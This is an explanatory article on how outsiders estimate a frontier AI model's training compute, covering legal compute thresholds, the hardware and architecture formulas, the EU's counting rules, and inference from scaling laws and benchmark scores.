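# Estimating a frontier AI developer's training compute: evidence from model performance and evidence from hardware records

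## Why do outsiders want to know how much compute trained a model?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. The largest developers train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and some models have taken more than ten times that. Several governments now impose legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but developers rarely publish the figure. Outsiders who need it must either infer it from what the model can do or calculate it from records of the chips used to train it.

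### What the number counts

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The number of operations per token rises with the number of parameters, so the total grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on a smaller, selected set of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. A training run is one such job from start to finish. Training compute does not include inference compute, which is the computation the finished model uses to answer questions.

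FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running one A100 at that speed for a week yields 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 A100s a year, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000. Real training runs need more chips or more time because chips don't reach their peak speed in practice.

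Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they exclude the cost of staff and of all computing other than the final large run.

### Who asks, and why

Regulators need to know how much compute trained a model to decide whether a law with a compute threshold covers its developer. They also have reason to doubt a reported figure just below the threshold, since the developer benefits from falling short. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes a worry among observers that companies will stop just below the legal threshold. A regulator would need a precise figure to tell whether such a company was slightly under or slightly over.

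Export-control officials want to know how much compute trained a model because it is evidence of what chips the developer used. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. If a Chinese developer's model appears to have taken more compute than its lawfully acquired chips could supply, officials may suspect that it used smuggled chips, as some did with DeepSeek. For a time, US export policy also used training compute directly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration introduced late in its term and which imposed requirements on models above 10^26 FLOP. The US government has since dropped the framework.

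Outsiders may also need to know how much compute developers use in order to verify an agreement to slow AI development. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei, who heads one of the leading developers, wants outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. If a slowdown took the form of a cap on training compute, each party would want proof that the others had kept to it. Heim and Koessler suggest that checks which protect trade secrets could support commitments between companies and even between states. Such checks would have to detect undeclared training runs and verify the size of declared ones.

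Finally, analysts use training compute to follow the field and forecast it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) drew on the research group's public database of notable models. The first entry with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The database has large gaps. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it listed for 2023. Kumar and Manning based their forecast on the same database, so an error in Epoch AI's estimates would carry over into their forecast.

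### The thresholds at the end of 2026

At least five enacted laws contain a compute threshold. Three are in force, and two take effect on January 1, 2027.

- European Union, AI Act: above 10^25 FLOP. In force; the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).
- California, SB 53: above 10^26 operations. In force since January 1, 2026, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes.
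- South Korea, AI Basic Act: 10^26 FLOP, together with two other criteria. In force since January 22, 2026, though the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports a grace period of at least a year for most fines.
- New York, RAISE Act: above 10^26 operations. Enacted, with an effective date of January 1, 2027 in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).
- Illinois, SB 315: above 10^26 operations. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*; its audit rules follow a year later.

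In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked.

Crossing a compute threshold has different legal effects in different places. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model for this category because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. South Korea applies other criteria in addition to compute. Shin & Kim's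 *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the model must also apply cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly.

The laws also differ from some of the technical literature on what belongs in the total. California and New York count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for counting only pretraining, on the grounds that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and that developers repeat it so often that constant re-measurement would be a burden. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. It noted that newer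 training methods had blurred the boundary between pretraining and later training. An investigator who has found only the pretraining job may therefore not have found all the compute that the laws count.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models over time. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025, and two above 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The Commission can amend the EU threshold, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to doing so. Kumar and Manning also examine a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast for that rule stays at 14 to 16 models a year. However, one developer's legal position would then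 depend on the size of another developer's largest run, which the other developer may never have published.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler give six reasons for regulating by training compute. The most important, and in their view the most controversial, is that compute correlates with risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Each of these links is only approximate, and they call the result a very crude proxy.

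The other reasons are practical. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned model and the planned amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for the run. That lets a regulator require precautions, such as security against theft of the model, while training is still under way. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small companies and university groups. Compute is hard to game because, with the same methods, a developer can't reduce it without getting a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular benchmark without giving up much real capability. Outsiders can also check compute, because the company that rents out the chips can see how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or its training data.

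Some of these considerations appear in statute. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. In doing so, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple that determination is, and whether outside parties can verify it. A threshold based on benchmark scores would do poorly on the first criterion, because developers cannot measure a model's capabilities before training it.

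Critics mostly question compute as a measure of risk. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that the measure could flag harmless systems and miss smaller dangerous ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Ansari argues that developers can now increase a model's capability after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then take only 10^24. Those numbers are illustrative, not experimental results, but models do gain capability this way, and none of the thresholds in Ansari's survey covers inference compute. Even so, Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen, the only role that Heim and Koessler recommend for them. The disagreement is mostly about what should come after the screen, and the screen still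 requires a reliable compute figure.

### Why developers keep the figure secret

Few companies have publicly disclosed using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies that had released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. Much of their guidance to European regulators therefore relies on limited data and informal conversations with company employees.

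Developers seldom explain why they withhold the figure, so part of the explanation has to be inferred from their incentives, most obviously competition. Because cost rises in proportion to compute, a rival could use the figure to estimate a developer's spending. The rival could also compare the figure with the model's public test scores to judge how much performance the developer's methods get from each operation. That would help the rival tell whether it was behind in technique or only in money. Anyone who also knew the number of parameters could estimate how much text the model was trained on. Companies guard these design choices as trade secrets.

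Developers also have legal reasons not to disclose their training compute. A developer that publishes a figure above a regulatory threshold concedes that the legal duties apply to it, and publishing a figure just below the threshold invites scrutiny. A company under export controls has another reason, because a large figure would lead people to ask which chips it used.

The law does little to make developers disclose their training compute. SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, but doesn't require them to include it in their public transparency reports, which must give details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.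 The developer may therefore still have the missing details, and someone with the right legal powers could ask for them.

### Two kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer releases a model without disclosing anything about its training. The model scores as well on public tests as a rival's model, which the rival says took 10^26 FLOP to train. An analyst infers that the new model probably took a similar amount of compute, which would put it right at California's threshold. The analyst is relying on capability evidence, using what the model can do to infer how the developer might have trained it.

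Now suppose an inspector obtains the log of the cluster on which the developer trained the model. It lists 8,000 A100s running for 12 weeks. At peak speed, those chips could have performed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the analyst's figure. If they averaged 40% of peak, the total was about 7 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. This method, called hardware accounting, estimates compute from the chips, how long they ran and the share of their peak speed they achieved.

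The analyst and the inspector may both have done their work correctly. The developer may have matched the rival's scores with far fewer operations because it had better training methods or because it trained its model on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. But the log may cover only one of two clusters, in which case the analyst's guess could be closer to the truth than the inspector's calculation.

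## How is training compute calculated when the details are known?

If the log covers every cluster, the inspector can calculate training compute by multiplying four numbers. An engineer who knows the model's design can calculate the same total from two other numbers, without the log. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out both calculations, and developers may use either.

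### Counting from the chips

The hardware method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the run achieved.

A hypothetical training run uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of an Nvidia H100. The chips run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation.

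10^4 × (7.776 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster mixes chip types, H is the average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each.

Developers often publish N and L already multiplied together, as chip-days or chip-hours. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database, works this through:

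2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI's post didn't give the peak speed or the utilisation. Epoch AI used the V100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers because a large company had trained the model in 2020, and it assumed 30% utilisation. If it had assumed 50%, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Counting from the model's design

The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model requires:

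C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a training step. Most parameters in a language model are weights. For each one, the chip multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Doing this through the whole model to predict a token is called the forward pass.

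The backward pass then calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is needed to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per parameter, and the two passes together take about six. Updating the parameters adds very little because developers do it only once per large batch of tokens.

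Suppose the model from the invented run has 200 billion active parameters and trained on 26 trillion tokens.

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

It is easy to put the wrong parameter count into the formula. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, P should count only the parameters used for each token. If the invented model had 1 trillion parameters in total, using that figure for P would give 1.6 × 10^26, which is five times too high and above California's threshold. The Commission's annex defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

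D must count tokens again each time the model trains on them. One model in the annex went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers normally count it as two, so mixing the conventions makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

The formula also omits attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with others in the same text. The compute it needs per token rises with the length of the text. In a Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a fuller calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model for which Meta published the details. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and passages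 of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of it. A model trained mainly on very long passages would need the fuller calculation.

### Comparing the two results

The invented figures were chosen to match, and real ones rarely match so closely. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

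A rough match between the two totals is still informative because the methods can draw on different records. The number of chips and the hours come from the cluster, while the parameters and tokens come from the model's configuration and the software that feeds it data. If the developer leaves a second cluster out of its logs, only the hardware total falls, and if it understates the number of tokens, only the architecture total falls.

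An inspector can make this comparison by solving for utilisation. At peak speed, the chips in the invented run could have performed 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The model's design required 3.1 × 10^25, so utilisation must have been about 40%, which is normal. If the logs had shown only 5,000 chips, utilisation would have been 80%. Epoch AI considers anything above 75% very unlikely even on a single chip, where no network slows the work down, so the inspector would have good reason to look for chips missing from the logs or an inflated token count. If the logs had shown 30,000 chips, utilisation would have been only 13%, and the inspector would want to know whether the chips had been idle or had done work that the developer hadn't declared.

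Developers usually calculate utilisation from the model's design, multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If the inspector puts that percentage into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out, leaving 6 × P × D again. The two totals will then agree even if the token count is false. To test the token count, the inspector has to compare the implied utilisation with what similar clusters achieve, or measure utilisation on the hardware. A developer that falsified both sets of records could still make them match, so the records need checks of their own.

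Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both the hardware and architecture estimates and take their geometric mean. When the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. If a regulator uses only one method, they favour the hardware method because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. Epoch AI prefers the architecture method for its database because it usually has to guess the utilisation to make a hardware estimate. These preferences are compatible, since Epoch AI relies on what developers publish, while a regulator may be able to demand the measured utilisation.

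### What remains uncertain with good data

**Utilisation.** Chips run below their peak speed mostly because they wait for data from memory, results from other chips or an earlier step to finish. A chip in use all day may still reach only 40% of its peak. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% for language models. The older figures that Epoch AI collected include about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. For the invented run, utilisation of 30 to 50% gives 2.3 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

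The assumed utilisation can change a model's legal category. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. It raised this threshold after consultation from the draft's 10^22, as reported in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). One example in the annex is an image generator that took 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at about 10^23 FLOP, or 1.08 × 10^23 before rounding. At 30%, the same chip-hours give 6.5 × 10^22, well below the threshold.

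A chip's peak speed depends on the length of the numbers it works with, and halving the length typically doubles the speed. If a run used 8-bit numbers but the inspector used the chip's 16-bit speed, the estimate would be half the true value, assuming the same utilisation. Under the Commission's rules, every operation counts equally regardless of precision, so the format matters only for choosing the right peak speed. But developers don't always report the format, and many runs mix several. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one V100. Its developers didn't state the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic, and those missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Data sheets may also list a speed that assumes many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Epoch AI advises against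 using that speed for training.

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. The run then typically goes back to its last saved copy and repeats the steps it had taken since then. The hardware log includes the repeated steps, but the token count may not. The difference is usually small. During Llama 3's training, hardware failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

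Deliberate repetition can add much more compute. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Recalculating everything amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter to eight, or 4.2 × 10^25 operations for the invented run. The Commission lets developers leave this recalculation out, so an inspector who measured every operation on the chips would get a figure a third higher than the one the developer has to report.

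**Reinforcement learning.** The model has to generate attempts at each task before the developer can train it on some or all of them. Generation needs only forward passes, at two operations per active parameter for each token, but the model may generate far more tokens than it is trained on. Suppose the invented model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. Generation takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 1.2 × 10^24. Applying the usual formula to the training tokens alone would miss more than half of the total compute.

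The imbalance can be far greater, as in Erben and colleagues' example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go by having it play against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. The ratio is that high because the system ran a long search before every move, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models. Erben and colleagues put the share of DeepSeek-R1's compute that went to all training after pretraining at about 20%, but that figure is for only one model.

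Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable. The model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of the generation time fetching parameters from memory, so utilisation is usually lower than in pretraining. Applying the pretraining utilisation figure to the whole job would overstate the total compute. An inspector needs separate hours and utilisation figures for generating text and for training on it.

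### What counts under the European guidelines

Measuring every operation perfectly still wouldn't settle which ones count toward the total. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the most detailed official answer. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

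The general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly updates the parameters, in pretraining or later. It also includes:

- Writing synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produces, if the public has no access to it. Discarded samples count too. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total.
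- Training any earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one or used as its starting point.

Developers may leave out:

- Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.
- Training the teacher (the stronger model) in distillation.
- Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning.
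- Exploratory experiments that contribute only through what the staff learn from them, and failed attempts at producing synthetic data.
- Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- The recalculation of intermediate results to save memory.

In distillation, the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. But if the teacher generates text for the new model and the developer keeps that text private, the compute used to generate it counts under the rule on synthetic data.

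Developers may use any estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. The margin is still fairly tight, because if a developer assumes 40% utilisation and the true figure is anywhere from 30 to 50%, that alone could put the estimate off by 25%. Outside estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI's highest confidence grade means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate.

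The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines, which state that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does. The European Commission's download page gives their publication date as July 18, 2025 and lists no later version. The AI Office has also published an FAQ that covers how the compute thresholds relate to the systemic-risk category, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The EU amended the AI Act itself in 2026, as the European Parliament notes, so a developer close to the threshold should read the annex alongside the amended law.

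### One model, four totals

Suppose the developer of the invented model now wants a smaller, cheaper one. The large model acts as the teacher and generates 10 trillion tokens of text. The developer keeps the best 1 trillion, adds 28 trillion tokens from other sources, and trains a dense model with 50 billion parameters on the combined 29 trillion tokens.

Training the small model took 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2.9 × 10^13), or 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the synthetic text took 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of which went into the text the developer kept. Training the teacher took 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

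| What the total includes | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| The above, plus writing the text that the developer kept | 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| The above, plus writing the text that the developer discarded | 1.27 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 4.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the Commission's rule for private synthetic data, the total is 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act would presume that the small model has high-impact capabilities. If the developer published all 10 trillion tokens, the compute used to generate them would no longer count and the total would fall to 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the model would be the same.

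Erben and colleagues would have put the total at 8.7 × 10^24 in either case. They argue that other developers could reuse synthetic text to train other models, so the compute for generating it doesn't belong to any one model. They also point out that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model wrote them. They would count the compute for generating text that is useful only to the model in training, such as its own attempts in reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act conflicts with their position because it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

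The Commission's rule is closer to the wording of the Act, but it can be hard to comply with. If the developer had bought the text from another company, it probably wouldn't know how many active parameters the other model had or what chips it ran on, so it couldn't use either formula without guessing.

Merged models can produce an even larger gap. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds up the compute for all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models doesn't multiply their capabilities in the same way. They concede that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

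These rules also affect what an inspector needs from the hardware records. Suppose the small model's developer used the same cluster for trial runs and evaluations that took another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A log of the whole cluster over that period would give a total of 1.47 × 10^25 FLOP, including work that the Commission excludes. To subtract that work, the inspector has to know what each job was for. Even that may not be enough if two jobs shared a chip, because standard tools can't measure utilisation separately for each process, as Erben and colleagues note. They suggest that developers would have to run the work that counts and the work that doesn't on separate hardware.

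## How is training compute inferred from a model's performance?

An outsider who lacks the cluster logs, parameter count and token count needed for the hardware and architecture formulas can usually still test the model and work backwards from its performance to its training compute. This is possible because of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of text it trained on. Within a model family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, performance improves predictably as compute rises.

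### From loss to compute

The best-known scaling law predicts pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

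L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A / P^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. α and β determine how quickly the extra loss shrinks as the model and the dataset grow.

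Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings. The constants they published were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a figure in the original paper. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published constants. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

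With these constants, the invented model with 200 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens would have this loss:

1.817 + 0.057 + 0.026 = 1.900

Suppose an analyst knows only the loss and wants to find the compute, 6 × P × D. The loss formula gives one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of parameters (P) and tokens (D) fit. For example, all four models below have a predicted loss of 1.900.

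| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 billion | 7.8 trillion | 17 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 200 billion | 26 trillion | 130 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 150 billion | 53 trillion | 355 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 100 billion | 310 trillion | 3,100 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

The model with 460 billion parameters reaches that loss with the least compute, so the loss alone gives the analyst only a minimum for training compute. To get a single estimate, the analyst has to know or assume the ratio of tokens to parameters. A common assumption is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that minimizes compute according to the corrected formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio changes little with the compute budget because α and β are nearly equal.

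Developers often choose a different ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 to 1 is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run. Earlier developers used too little text for the size of their models. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. By the corrected formula, a model trained at the ratio that needs the least compute could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. An analyst who assumed that ratio would therefore have underestimated Gopher's compute by a factor of about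 two.

The analyst would also need a very precise loss figure. At a loss of 1.900, ten times as much compute would lower the loss by only about 0.03, so an error of 0.01 in the measured loss would change the estimate by a factor of about two. The constants aren't known that precisely either, since the standard error of E alone is 0.03 in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the trend curves slightly, so projections from small models differ from projections from larger ones. Today's largest models are far bigger than any they used for the fit.

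In practice, developers rarely publish pretraining loss, although some proposals would limit it directly. Loss figures from different developers are also comparable only if the developers used the same text and split it into tokens in the same way. Most outside estimates therefore start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

### From benchmark scores to compute

Epoch AI uses benchmarks when it can find little about a model's design, data or hardware. Its procedure has six steps:

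1. Collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute, such as Meta's Llama 3 family.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that relates the score to the logarithm of training compute.
3. Find the unknown model's score on each curve and read off the matching compute.
4. Cross-validate the result by leaving out some of the scores and checking that the estimates are still reasonable.
5. Where possible, restrict the reference models to those with similar algorithmic efficiency, meaning that they get about as much performance from a given amount of compute.
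6. Combine the result with anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

The curve is a sigmoid, shaped like a stretched letter S. It is flat at the bottom, where the tasks are too hard for the models, and at the top, where nearly all the answers are correct. In between, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points.

Cross-validation tests whether the estimate depends too heavily on a few scores, but it can't detect errors caused by differences in training methods. If the unknown model's developer used better methods than the developers of the reference models, every curve will overestimate the compute, whichever scores the analyst leaves out.

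The choice of reference models is therefore very important. When Epoch AI estimated compute for leading language models from 2024, it used only reference models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Older models needed more compute to reach the same scores, so including them would have made the estimates too high. But the analyst must judge the unknown model's efficiency without knowing its compute, usually from its release date and what the developer has published about its methods.

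There are also few suitable reference models. Compute data are much more limited for closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private), especially recent ones, according to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Analysts therefore often have to compare a closed model with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, those models have inflated scores for their compute, and comparing a closed model with them would underestimate its compute unless its scores were similarly inflated.

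The last step is combining the estimates. A standard method is to average them on a logarithmic scale, giving the more precise one more weight. Suppose the estimate from benchmarks is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and the estimate from news reports about the developer's chips is 10^25 FLOP, give or take a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of 2.7. This is closer to the hardware estimate because that one is more precise. Epoch AI combined the two kinds of evidence in a similar way for Google's Gemini Ultra.

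### A worked example

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared models' scores on it with their training compute. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a reference model took 10^25 FLOP and scored 50%, and the unknown model scored 56%. The difference of 6 points is half of 12, so it corresponds to half of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale:

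10^25 × 10^(6/12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The unknown model therefore took about 3.2 times as much compute as the reference model, if the two were equally efficient. If the score could be off by 3 points either way, or about six questions, the estimate could be off by a factor of 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, in either direction. That gives a range of 1.8 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it above the European threshold and below California's.

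This range is too narrow because it includes only the error in the test score. Models trained with the same compute can have quite different scores. Denain found that newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4, outperformed older ones trained with the same compute. If differences in method could change the score by 10 points either way, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 6.8 in either direction. The range would then be 4.6 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which extends below the European threshold and above California's.

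Using more benchmarks reduces only part of the error. If nine benchmarks like this one each had an independent error of 3 points, averaging would reduce the factor of 1.8 to about 1.2. But better training methods tend to raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once, and averaging does much less to reduce the error this causes.

A benchmark whose scores rise faster with compute is not always more useful for estimating it. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Denain found that scores rose about 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an error of 3 points would change the compute estimate by a factor of only 1.5. However, the models' scores were scattered much more widely around that trend than on GPQA Diamond.

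### Why a nearly perfect score reveals so little

The 12-point rule applies only to the steep part of the curve. On an invented benchmark, scores run from 0 to 100% and rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at the middle of the sigmoid. For a model that scores 50%, an error of 3 points changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8. For a model that scores 95%, the same error makes the estimate 11 times too high if the true score is 92%, or 94 times too low if it is 98%. A score of 100% gives no upper limit on compute, since any larger amount would fit equally well.

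A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, which makes them hard to tell apart. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The method therefore works worst on the newest and strongest models unless analysts keep adding harder tests. Very hard tests have a similar problem at first, because models that score close to zero are also hard to tell apart.

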